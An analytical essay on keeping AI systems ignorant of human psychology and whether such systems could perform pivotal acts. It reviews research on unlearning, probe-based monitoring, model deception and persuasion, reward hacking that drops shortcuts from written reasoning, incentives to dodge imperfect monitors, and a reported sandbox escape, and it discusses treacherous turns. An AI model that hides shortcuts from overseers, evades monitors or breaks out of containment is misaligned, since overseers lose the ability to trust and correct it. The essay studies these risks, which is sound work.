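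Knowledge of people should be harder to keep out of an AI than knowledge of distant aliens. No aliens are visible, so an AI can ignore them without leaving gaps in its picture of the world. But people have shaped almost everything near a working AI. If it ignores them, its predictions of everything from water pressure to delivery times will have errors it can't explain, and each error gives it a reason to look for the missing cause.

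Arbital's second design relies on whitelisting by human monitors, who might face a new line of thought about people every second, or 86,400 a day. A monitor who spent a minute on each could check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so checking them all would take 180 monitors a day. The AI could also learn about people while working on an approved subject. From production schedules, for example, it could discover how long each engineer takes to object.

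Hubinger worries that an AI confined to approved subjects could build another AI that isn't. The same problem can arise in ordinary engineering work. Operators might ask for a factory controller that learns to prevent delays. If workers cause most of the delays, the controller will learn their habits, even if the AI that designed it never thought about workers. Arbital's second design would therefore have to stop the AI from creating human models in other systems, and Arbital suggests combining this design with general limits on building other AIs.

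### Removing knowledge after training

Developers could instead train a model on everything and then try to remove what it knows about people. This would let them use ordinary training methods, but knowledge has proved hard to remove permanently, even on narrow subjects. Unlearning methods train a finished model further to make its internal response to unwanted text useless while leaving its other responses intact. Rathi and Radford applied a leading unlearning method to medicine. Their largest model became very bad at medical text, but it began to regain the ability almost as soon as they fine-tuned it on such text.

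O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of an unwanted subject. In ordinary tests it worked about as well as filtering. Unlike filtering, it also often prevented the model from using a dangerous fact contained in the passage it had just been given. But its effect wore off quickly when they continued training the model on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject. The filtered models still lacked the unwanted knowledge after the same training.

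This difference matters for an AI that keeps learning engineering on the job. If its ignorance of people came from circuit breaking, learning about turbines might gradually and accidentally undo it. O'Brien and colleagues got their best results by combining filtering with circuit breaking. Even then, the model could answer the dangerous questions after someone had both fine-tuned it on the subject and given it a passage containing the answer.

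A newer approach steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a separate part of the model during training, so that developers can later delete that part. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, methods of this kind can work even when developers have labeled only half of the unwanted examples, because the model tends to learn the unlabeled ones in the same place. This would be a great advantage for psychology, which is hard to label. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested removable modules in models of up to 5 billion parameters. After the researchers deleted a module, retraining the model on that subject was about as hard as training a model that had learned from filtered data, and much harder than retraining one that had gone through unlearning.

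Developers could use such a module to compare the same AI with and without its knowledge of people. However, they can delete a module cleanly only if the rest of the model doesn't depend on it. That is plausible for knowledge of virology, but less plausible for knowledge of people in a model that learned from human language, because even following an instruction involves some idea of what the speaker wants.

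### Watching for thoughts about people

Rathi and Radford also tested the kind of monitoring that STEM AI would need. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to classify each token as medical or not. The probe worked almost as well on the filtered models as on ordinary ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The filtered models were much less useful for distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

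This is close to what a behaviorist AI would need. The AI's internal activity would show that a passage was about people, but would not contain the distinctions that make knowledge of people useful, such as the one between a convinced reviewer and a tired one. This also gives some support to Garrabrant's view that overseers could learn to recognize the subject of an AI's thoughts.

Rathi and Radford think the filtered models were separating tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not. If so, the result is less encouraging. A probe might raise the same alarm for a new alloy as for a person, because both would be unfamiliar. And as an AI gradually learned about people, they would become more familiar to it, so the signal might fade just when overseers needed it. The test also covered text the models were reading, not plans they were making, and the models had no reason to hide anything.

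### Christiano's objections

If people grade an AI's answers, the AI may learn to predict what a person would say instead of honestly reporting what it knows. In 2021, Christiano considered preventing this by hiding information about people from the AI. An AI without that information could not make such predictions by reusing a human model. Christiano accepted that this would defeat the specific arguments he had recently given for why the problem was hard to avoid, but he still thought it was probably not a good remedy.

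One reason was leakage. The AI would learn something about human reasoning from the objects around it, and might end up giving a mixture of honest answers and predictions of what people would say. He thought moderate leakage might be harmless, but it would make him "quite uncomfortable". Training would also leak knowledge of people, because teaching an AI to answer human questions teaches it which concepts people use. The AI could then learn to translate its knowledge into what a person would conclude from the same observations, even if other facts about people were hidden from it.

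Christiano's broader worry was "security through obscurity", protecting a system by hoping that attackers never learn how it works. Security engineers prefer a system that stays safe even if everything except a secret key is public. A behaviorist AI has no such key. Its safety depends on a fixed set of facts about the people it works for staying hidden, even as the AI gets better at working things out. He preferred methods that would be safe even if the AI understood both people and its own training.

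Proponents could reply that a task AI only has to stay ignorant until it finishes its job, and that its designers can limit how capable it becomes. This is a fair answer if the job is short, but a weaker one if the pivotal act takes years or requires an AI so capable that it could learn about people in an afternoon. Christiano said he might return to the idea if other approaches turned out to be dead ends, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

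He also pointed out a puzzle about how to measure success. Developers could use a second program, the tester, to try to extract facts about people from the AI's internal activity, and train the AI until the tester fails. This works for a fact that the tester cannot have in advance. Suppose developers toss a coin to decide which of two engineers will review a design. Guessing would identify the reviewer half the time, so if the tester is right 90% of the time after reading the AI's internals, the AI must have information about who the reviewer is.

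"People grow careless when they are tired" is a different sort of fact, because developers can't repeat the training in worlds where it is false. A tester that can answer questions about human carelessness may be using its own knowledge instead of the AI's. Developers could try to prevent this by giving the tester too little time or computing power to learn about people itself, but then the AI might hold the knowledge in a form that such a weak tester couldn't read.

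Researchers who study economic forecasts have met a milder form of this problem. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested whether language models remember past US economic growth by giving them only a date and asking how the economy had done. Models trained on text from before that date could not have known, yet some scored as high as 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1. General assumptions about dates and eras were enough to beat chance. O'Brien and colleagues had similar trouble with their biology questions, where choosing the longest of four answers was right 46% of the time.

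Arunkumar and colleagues solved the problem by comparing each modern model with one that could not know the answers, on the same questions. To test for knowledge of people this way, developers would need a comparison model that certainly had none. If they could make one, they would already know how to keep that knowledge out and would have little need for the test.

### Which traces matter

A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay proposed quantum field theory, which may be the only subject free of human ideas, as a benchmark for finding where such ideas enter. Another participant replied, more practically, that the aim is only to avoid particular hazards.

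So developers can leave the metal press's two start buttons in the drawings. The buttons reveal that people have two hands, which does not help an AI get a bad design approved. Knowing that one approver misses errors after five o'clock does help, so the developers would remove the approval times and leave the rest in.

Focusing on hazards also makes Christiano's puzzle easier, because developers can vary many facts about particular operators, though not human nature. They could randomly assign ten reviewers to designs and hide the assignments from the tester, which would name the right reviewer 10% of the time by guessing. If reading the AI's internals raised this to 60%, they would know that the AI was keeping track of its reviewers. The tester could know about people in general, as long as it didn't know the assignments.

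The commenter who proposed the benchmark worried that pressure to reduce total human modeling could produce systems that did less of it, but mostly in implicit ways that are hard to understand. Another commenter expected developers to overlook human traces in their own work, because people are bad at noticing what they take for granted. Randomly assigning reviewers would expose an AI that had learned to tell them apart, even if nobody understood how, but not one that had learned a weakness common to all ten.

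## Whether ignorance of psychology prevents deception and manipulation

Suppose that developers have kept an engineering AI ignorant of people, despite all the ways in which such knowledge can leak in, and that the AI now designs bridges. Its operators could still approve a dangerous bridge or lose control of the AI. There are four main routes to such an outcome:

| Route | Example | What the AI has to know about people |
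|---|---|---|
| Planned deception | The AI opens its report with results from a simulator that the chief inspector trusts too much | What the inspector believes and how the inspector will react |
| Selection | Developers keep whichever designs the inspectors approve, including some with faults that no inspector can see | Nothing |
| Attacks on software or hardware | The AI submits a file that makes the checking program print "pass" without running the check | Little or nothing |
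| Learning after deployment | The AI works out from returned drawings which inspector is careless, and then plans a deception | Nothing at first |

### Planned deception

Psychologists have long taken deliberate deception as a sign of theory of mind. A deceiver's plan depends on someone else holding a false belief, so the deceiver must understand that other people can be wrong. A review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), traces this argument to Wimmer and Perner's 1983 work. If the argument is right, an AI that cannot represent people's beliefs cannot plan to change them.

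Comparisons between models fit this argument but don't test it well. According to the same review, Hagendorff found in 2024 that GPT-4 could use deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. In a game of murder and accusation that O'Gara studied in 2023, killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with murder more often than killers controlled by smaller models. But GPT-4 was better than its predecessors at nearly everything, so neither result shows that theory of mind made the difference. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, proposed making theory of mind part of safety testing. In a series of freely downloadable models, they found that theory of mind had improved less than reading comprehension, which gives some hope that a model can read well without having much theory of mind.

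A better test changes what the deceived person knows without changing the model. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, had two models play an automated trader that buys shares after a secret tip about a merger. The trader must then say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. The manager who gets the answer either has already seen the tip or knows only the trader's report, and a lie can mislead her only if she hasn't seen the tip. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favored concealment before it picked an answer. This preference was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other when the manager had not seen the tip, although concealment earned the trader nothing extra.

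The effect was 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively worded ones. Even so, both models took some account of what Amy knew, which an AI that could not represent her knowledge could not have done.

Shkolnikov also tested where the models' tactics came from. Some prompts gave the trader the goal of keeping its gains and explained that naming a secret source would reverse the trade. Others also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in one model and 24 in the other. Human writing contains a huge number of such tactics, and an AI that had never read it would have to invent its own.

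A model of people can lead even a well-meaning AI to hide things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant that shares a person's goals perfectly may still do best by withholding some information if the person makes more mistakes when given all of it. For example, an AI might cut a forty-page list of risks to four pages because it has learned that its operators choose badly after reading forty. A behaviorist AI could not learn this, so it would not have that reason to shorten the list.

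The most direct test would be to weaken a model's theory of mind and then measure how well it deceives, but nobody appears to have published one. The existing experiments support only the conclusion that an AI without theory of mind would be much worse at tailoring a lie to its victim. It might still be good at persuading people in ways that don't depend on who they are.

### Persuasion without knowing the listener

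Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacks some of the facts. Two particular facts would win the target over, but if the persuader reveals everything, the target will choose a different proposal. A careful persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants. The persuader could see this information in half of the games. In the other half it was hidden, and the persuader had to ask for it or guess.

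Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used three kinds of target, beginning with a program that responded only to relevant facts. The table gives the share of games that each persuader won:

| Target | o3, mind hidden | People, mind hidden | o3, mind shown | People, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
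| People playing a role with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People acting on their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 could not see the target's mind, it did no better against the program than random disclosure would have. Yet it persuaded about half of the role-players. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. o3 hardly tried to learn about its human targets. With people acting on their own values, it averaged 0.6 questions about what they knew or wanted and 5.1 disclosed facts per game, while human persuaders averaged 1.3 questions and 2.6 facts.

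The results do not show that an AI ignorant of people would persuade them equally well. OpenAI trained o3 on a great deal of human writing, so o3 may have repeated arguments that usually work on people. Successful persuasion was not always manipulation. People in the role-playing games never made a worse choice than the program would have made from the same information, and they made a better one in 19% of the games. Seeing the target's mind may help a great deal, as the jump from 43% to 94% suggests, but that comparison included only 41 games and was not significant under looser rules for including games.

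Much larger trials have also found that the amount of information matters more than tailoring. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model personal details about its listener made little difference. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and a larger share of their claims were false than those of less persuasive models.

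Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a larger benefit from tailoring in an experiment where 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, its odds of bringing them closer to its side were about 80% higher than a human debater's. Without those facts, it did about as well as the human debaters. Tailoring can help in some settings, but Hackenburg's trial covered many more people, issues and models, so it is the better guide to how much tailoring usually helps.

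An engineering AI could overwhelm its reviewers with information without knowing anything about them. If it attached 5,000 pages of calculations to a bridge design, the reviewers might approve the bridge because they found nothing wrong in the part they had time to read. A ban on modeling humans would not prevent this, but a limit on the length of reports would help.

### Selection

False beliefs can also arise when nobody, human or machine, is trying to cause them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an AI produces 1,000 bridge designs. One is good, ten have a dangerous fault that inspectors can't see, and the other 989 have faults that inspectors always catch. Inspectors pass a good design 90% of the time. On average they accept the ten designs with hidden faults and 0.9 good ones, so the share of accepted designs that are bad is

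10 / (10 + 0.9) ≈ 92%

The earlier audit calculation compared an AI that models its inspectors with one that does not, but here the AI knows nothing about people. The share of accepted designs that are bad depends on how many good designs the AI produces for each one with a hidden fault. If the AI improved until 100 of its designs were good and ten still had hidden faults, only 10% of the accepted designs would be bad. Without that improvement, a load test that exposed nine of the ten hidden faults would reduce the share from 92% to about 53%. Teaching the AI less psychology would not change any of these figures.

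Training can make the problem worse. About nine in ten of the accepted designs contain a hidden fault. If developers reward the AI for producing designs like these, it may learn to produce such faults regularly, simply because designs with them get accepted.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the hand seemed to be doing better. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

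The program that controlled the hand had no model of the people watching it, but the system also included a second program that learned to predict which clips people would prefer, and the first program trained on those predictions. By Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, the second program was a very simple human model, so a strict ban on human models would have ruled it out. People could have scored every attempt themselves instead, which would have taken far more of their time, but the same mistake could still have happened. A sensor that measured pressure on the ball would have been a better safeguard.

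A machine that knows little about people can also create false beliefs that a better-informed machine would avoid. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2022), in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, simulated a robot that shares a kitchen with a person. The floor is wet, but the person can't see this and relies on a warning sign. A robot that considered only its own task took the shortest path and knocked the sign over, and the person slipped. A robot that took account of what the person could see walked around the sign, which took slightly longer. Klassen and colleagues wrote the simulated person's behavior by hand, so the simulation demonstrates the problem but doesn't show how often such accidents happen. On a real bridge, an AI might remove a painted stripe that adds no strength, without knowing that inspectors use it to spot a bent beam.

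### Training on what people approve of

More recent experiments on selection have used language models, which already know a great deal about people. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on approval in two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs. The training made people with only a few minutes to check an answer more likely to accept a wrong one, but it did not make the models better at the tasks. The same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users would reward manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the rest. Emmons and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that training on human feedback teaches language models to mislead.

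A ban on human models would probably hinder the chatbot more than the model that writes short programs. The chatbot has to tell users apart to treat 2% of them differently, which would be hard for an AI with no knowledge of people. The other model needs no such knowledge to learn that tangled code gets fewer complaints than clear code with a visible error. Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that when evaluators see only part of what an AI does, training can favor an AI that makes its work look better than it is. For example, a software agent might learn to suppress error messages because evaluators give higher scores when they see fewer errors.

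Recommender systems, which choose the next video or article for a user, need only a shallow model of humans. They can learn that people who clicked on one thing tend to click on another, without representing what anyone believes. In 2021, Evans and Kasirzadeh described how such a system could change its users' opinions and preferences to keep them engaged for longer, which they called user tampering. In their simulation, a recommender learned to make users more extreme early on because this made their later clicks easier to predict. The simulation shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people's tastes. It also suggests that this kind of manipulation would still be possible under a ban that allowed statistics about average behavior.

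In October 2026, Google published an example from its own training that involves reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that Google analyzed to estimate the effect of applying training pressure directly to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

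Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run in which the training could no longer draw on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

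Google's model could model people, since Google trains its models on human writing, but the result does not seem to depend on that ability. If reasoning that mentions a shortcut earns a lower score, training will favor reasoning that leaves the shortcut out. The same could happen to an AI that thought only about bridges, if its developers penalized it whenever its notes mentioned a fault.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentive behind such results. An agent earns a reward for completing its mission and receives a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule raises the agent's average score whenever the extra reward is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose breaking a rule earns 10 extra points and getting caught loses 50. If the monitor catches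 30% of violations, breaking the rule loses 5 points on average. If further training makes violations harder to detect, so that the monitor catches only 10%, breaking the rule gains 5 points on average, so more training can make the agent less safe. The calculation applies to any agent and monitor, whether or not the agent knows that people built the monitor.

Developers cannot yet reliably tell how strongly their training favors hidden faults. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. If the method proves reliable, developers could apply it to an AI that knows nothing about people just as well as to a chatbot.

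### Attacks on software and hardware

An AI that wants to avoid its inspectors' judgment may find it easier to attack their computers than to deceive them. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts many downloadable AI models, models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to Shkolnikov, the models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into other organizations' systems. Shkolnikov considers this strong evidence of what the models can do and of how hard they are to control, but not of any wish to deceive, because the test gave them their goal and a surrounding program kept them working on it.

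These models had read plenty of human writing, so the incident does not show what an AI that had read none could do. But finding a flaw in a program mainly requires understanding the program. A STEM AI that could write control software for a factory would have much of the necessary knowledge. For finding flaws in hardware, a good knowledge of physics and electronics might be enough.

The ban would still make some attacks harder, as Kumar and Garrabrant expected. An AI that knew nothing about people would be bad at guessing passwords or persuading an employee to open a file, but no worse at exploiting a program's memory errors. So developers would also need to isolate the AI's computers, and perhaps leave computer security out of its training along with psychology.

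### Learning about people after deployment

In the 2021 debate, Shah mostly accepted that a STEM AI would be safe if it was only somewhat more intelligent than people. He was concerned about a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can take control. To succeed, the AI would have to predict what people would notice and how they would respond, and a STEM AI would not know enough to do this.

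Shah was much more worried about a STEM AI far beyond human ability, and thought it reasonable to worry that such an AI would have goals. If it did, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might then learn about people very quickly and carry out a treacherous turn after all. Shah thought an AI trained by iterated amplification might be safer at that level, because its developers could hope to have taught it to help people before it became so capable.

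Garrabrant replied that nobody should rely on a STEM AI forever, because people would eventually have to bring human values into the future, which an AI without human models could not do for them. Garrabrant accepted that this postpones the problem, and Shah had no objection to postponing it. They were less sure whether an AI could do a useful job before it became too intelligent. As a silly example, Garrabrant suggested turning Jupiter into a supercomputer, inventing a way to scan brains and running a large organization of simulated people. Neither knew how intelligent an AI would have to be to do that.

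How fast an AI learns about people also depends on what it can observe. An AI that receives only temperatures from a furnace will learn little about its operators, however fast it thinks. One that reads their comments on 200 drawings a day will have 6,000 examples of their judgment after a month. Operators can slow this learning by returning measurements instead of comments and by keeping the AI off the internet. These precautions would be least effective against the kind of AI that Shah feared, which might learn much more from each comment or find a way around the restrictions.

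### Reasoning about agents in general

An AI might not need to learn about people in particular to deceive its overseers. It could work out that something checks its designs, and that any checker with limited time has to leave some parts unchecked. Suppose a bridge has 10,000 joints and the inspectors test 100 at random. If the AI puts a fault in one joint, the inspectors have a 1% chance of finding it. The AI can calculate this without knowing whether the inspectors are people or machines.

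Knowledge of the inspectors would matter more for a smaller bridge. If the bridge had 200 joints and the inspectors tested 100, an AI that knew nothing about the inspectors would get caught half the time. An AI that knew they always tested the joints nearest the road would put the fault somewhere else and never get caught. Ignorance of people therefore protects operators best when they can check a large share of the AI's work, and much less when the design is very large, as a pivotal act might well require.

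This is why Garrabrant and Shah would have extended the ban to reasoning about agents in general, although Garrabrant considered such reasoning less dangerous than reasoning about people. If a powerful AI needed some reasoning of this kind, it might need only some parts of agency. For example, it might decide how to divide its computing effort among the parts of a problem without ever thinking of itself or anything else as an agent. Garrabrant did not know whether such an AI could do enough.

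The ban is thus most valuable for an AI that is only somewhat more capable than people, works for a short time and sees little of its operators. It would make such an AI much worse at planning lies and at exploiting a particular person's weaknesses. It would do little about break-ins or hidden faults that training favors by accident, so operators would still need physical tests and isolated computers.

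## Whether a world-altering act can be carried out without predicting people

Keeping an AI ignorant of people is worthwhile only if such an AI could carry out a pivotal act. The people the act is meant to stop will respond to it, so somebody has to predict what they will do. The behaviorist proposal can still work if the operators, rather than the AI, make these predictions.

### Four jobs

Carrying out a pivotal act involves four tasks: choosing an act that would prevent the catastrophe, inventing the technology, deploying it, and keeping the result in place once others respond.

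Choosing an act mainly requires forecasting what people will do. In a 2022 list hosted by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak uses" of AI, which would stop everyone else even though the AI was too weak to be dangerous. He writes that people can't do the job without AI because opponents of roughly equal ability don't want it done. To judge a candidate act, operators have to estimate how many such opponents there are, how fast they would recover and whether governments would help them. Operators can make these estimates before switching the AI on, using the ordinary knowledge of people that the AI lacks.

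Inventing the technology takes the least knowledge of people, provided that an AI can learn the engineering without it. But developers still could not test the technology freely. Yudkowsky points out that people would notice a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs. The technology would have to work almost at once, in conditions where its designers had never been able to test it.

The other two jobs vary more from one act to another. For three acts that appear in the literature, the table lists what somebody would have to know or predict about people:

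| Job | Melting all GPUs | Running copies of researchers' brains | Proving a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the act | How fast others would replace their chips | Whether the copied researchers would cooperate and succeed | Whether anyone would stop building AI in return for the proof |
| Inventing the technology | Nothing about minds | How brains work as tissue | Nothing |
| Deploying it | Where people are, and how chip owners would react | How a few volunteers would react | Nothing |
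| Keeping the result | How people would rebuild chips or disguise them | What competitors would do in the meantime | Whether whoever receives the proof keeps the bargain |

### Melting GPUs

Yudkowsky has said that he would not choose this act, partly because the machines would have to find GPUs in an open world full of complications. Many of those complications involve people. If the machines had to disable a billion chips, and one in every million of those shutdowns killed someone, the act would kill 1,000 people. A shutdown could kill someone if, for example, the chip was running a scanner that a surgeon was relying on.

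To avoid such deaths, the AI needs at least a physical concept of people. It has to know what a human body is, what heat and chemicals do to one, and which machines keep one alive. Without this knowledge, it would treat a hand resting on a laptop like any other warm surface. This knowledge doesn't concern what anyone believes or wants, so a behaviorist AI could have it, just as it could know how hard a train can brake before standing passengers fall over.

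Other deaths would depend on how people reacted. When a hospital's computers fail, the staff may switch to paper within an hour or may lose track of their patients. Operators could anticipate this and tell the AI to spare everything in hospitals and aircraft, but each exemption would leave chips that somebody could use for AI. If the exemptions covered 2% of a billion chips, 20 million would remain. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so a small fraction of those 20 million might be enough.

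Operators could also settle unforeseen cases while the machines were at work, but only slowly. If one chip in 10,000 presented a case that the instructions didn't cover, operators would have 100,000 cases to settle. A hundred operators who each settled 50 a day would need 20 days, and chip owners would spend those days protecting what they had left.

Making the result last is even harder. A commenter under *pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* argued that if a system melted all GPUs and then shut down, this would not count as a pivotal act, because people would build more. The system would have to keep melting them until the world had reached some better arrangement. That fits badly with the idea of a task AI, which is supposed to do jobs that end.

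In another online discussion, a skeptic expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. Suppose the machines recognize GPUs by their layout, and a chip designer spreads the same circuits over several ordinary-looking parts. Machines with a fixed definition would miss the new design. To stay ahead of the designer, they would have to update the definition by predicting what the designer would try next, which requires modeling a human. The operators could update the definition instead, but only if they were still free to do so.

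A commenter under *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* predicted that if a project used an AI to destroy the chip factories, every government on Earth would treat the project as an enemy and then rebuild the factories, in a more hostile world than before. The commenter concluded that an AI "freakishly skilled at designing nanomachines but nothing else" would not be enough. It would have to be able to defeat every country's armed forces, and the team would then have to replace existing governments or win them over. This assumes that governments would know whom to blame and would not see the act as a rescue. Operators who assumed otherwise would still be predicting how nearly two hundred governments would react, without their AI's help.

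### Running copies of researchers' brains

Whole-brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* gives two reasons to want it. Developers could run alignment researchers faster instead of having to make them more productive, and a copy of a human might deserve more trust than a language model. In the discussion after the 2021 debate, audience member Donald Hobson imagined giving copied researchers a virtual century in five minutes, which would require running them about ten million times faster than normal. At ten thousand times normal speed, the figure in Arbital's example, a century would take less than four days. Yudkowsky expects the leaders to stay ahead for a few months, which is more than enough time at either speed.

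Of the three acts, this one suits a behaviorist AI best. Deployment involves a few volunteers in a laboratory, and the operators can talk to them. Afterward, the copied researchers, who are people themselves, do most of the work that requires understanding people.

The technology may be harder to invent, though. One participant in an online discussion of pivotal acts thought that getting a limited AI to do neuroscience well enough might be the main obstacle. Another suggested that the AI could design a scanning system and try it first on living tissue without a brain, then on increasingly complex animals. This would reduce the AI's need to simulate human brains as test cases. For the last test, the original person's friends could talk to the copy to check whether it thinks like the original.

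Two objections concern timing. *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers must partially understand the brain before they can copy one, and that AI developers will probably adopt any powerful partial insights. This objection applies more to years of published research than to a single project in which a task AI does most of the work. The other objection is that a computer able to run a human mind could already run an AI at least as capable, so dangerous AI would come first. Supporters reply that a limited AI could also design the necessary computers, and that its operators need not share them.

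The operators would still have to predict the copies, and nobody has observed how fifty people behave after working together for two centuries. Joe Collman, another audience member in 2021, raised the problem of prediction for a related scheme in which huge numbers of simulated people answer questions together. Someone inside such a system who was asked a trivial question might decide to explain how to save lives instead. Garrabrant replied that the people inside could see that they would help most by doing their own part. Hobson thought a small group would probably preserve human values roughly intact, but a very large one might produce ideas that spread because they were catchy.

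Even if the copies solved the alignment problem, competitors could ignore the solution. The copies would then have to persuade those competitors or plan another act, which would involve the same four jobs.

### Proving a theorem

Proving a theorem is an almost perfect task for an AI without human models, because a machine can check the proof, so no person has to judge it. Yudkowsky's example depends on aliens who will trade a safe superintelligence for the proof. In 2021, Garrabrant invented a similar example, a universe in which reversing one hash would unlock unlimited computing power. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the original but extremely hard to reverse. People could use the computing power to run the huge organization of simulated people directly.

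Garrabrant did not think our universe works this way, but meant the example to show that whether a STEM AI could save the world depends on facts about the world as well as on how intelligence works. In both stories, something outside the AI makes the world safe once the AI gives a correct answer, so the operators have little left to predict.

We know of no world-altering act that can be carried out without predicting people. A proof of a famous conjecture would not stop anyone from building AI. A theorem showing that a particular AI design was safe would matter much more, but developers would have to adopt the design, and judging whether they would requires predicting people.

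### Whether engineering is enough

Yudkowsky's hope of using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems leaves everything else to the operators. In the 2021 discussion, Ben Pace argued more generally that someone who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could surely have found ways to turn them into strategic influence, and that other advanced technologies could help too. Pace agreed that the obvious ways to use nuclear weapons sounded unethical, and suggested that an inventor might instead offer the world so much value that others would let the inventor steer.

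Pace's inventor has an ordinary human understanding of people, so the technology in the example doesn't need to model them. But influence over people works through their hopes and fears, which the inventor would have to judge correctly. Shah thought gaining such influence would be hard for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Hobson could not see how someone could take over the world even with a magic map that destroyed any city they touched on it. There is some historical support for these doubts. The United States was already a major power when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

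Shah would have bet that great scientific knowledge alone could not be enough to take over the world, but thought 99% confidence was probably a bit too high. Garrabrant also thought such knowledge was unlikely to be enough. They disagreed more about how well people could oversee an AI that did understand humans.

Kumar and Garrabrant had raised a related objection to their own proposal in 2019. Even if an AI mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom), it isn't obvious how anyone would use this to produce a good future. Giving everyone, or a few people, a superintelligent system that doesn't contain their values would not necessarily bring about what they value. People or other systems would first have to turn useful goals into precise tasks that don't mention humans, without relying on an AI that has human models.

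A pivotal act makes the objection less serious because it aims for much less than a good future. In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky says that he would accept a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Operators would also need to translate only one goal. For example, they might turn "stop others from building a catastrophic AI" into "build a brain scanner with this resolution". However, the new goal leaves out the forecast that the scanner would prevent the catastrophe. If that forecast is wrong, the AI can build a perfect scanner without detecting that it won't help.

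Steve Byrnes asked in 2021 for a plausible story of how such an AI would be used. An AI that couldn't interact with people seemed to him unable to take over the world or solve the whole alignment problem. He found the idea of using it to invent brain scanning helpful but not fully convincing. Garrabrant admitted he had no good story that relied on actual physics. In a later online exchange, a commenter wrote that nobody had offered a plausible plan for using a STEM AI to stop someone else from building an unrestricted AI the following year.

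One answer was that no such plan would be needed if confining an AI to a closed environment reduced its performance little or not at all, since even selfish developers would then confine their own. The reply was that developers would want AI for jobs such as improving medicine. An AI that helps doctors has to know about patients, so developers would still be tempted to build unrestricted systems.

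Collman's objection was that someone might gain control of the world by conventional means and still face the danger from AI: "I'm in charge but there's still the problem". One reply is that control could give people more time to solve it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that if people could pause the development and spread of AGI, researchers could take as long as they needed to work out how to give an AI human values. But the pause has to last and the people in charge have to use it well, neither of which depends much on how good the AI is at engineering.

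Hubinger's overview of eleven proposals adds that a STEM AI could make matters worse. It is the only one of the eleven that cannot do alignment work, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, including how to align AI with them. But its inventions might make powerful AI easier to build. If it made computing a hundred times cheaper, a $1 billion training run would cost $10 million, and many more groups could afford one, with no better idea of how to control the result. Hubinger compared this to a "vulnerable world", Nick Bostrom's term for one in which some technology makes the devastation of civilization likely by default.

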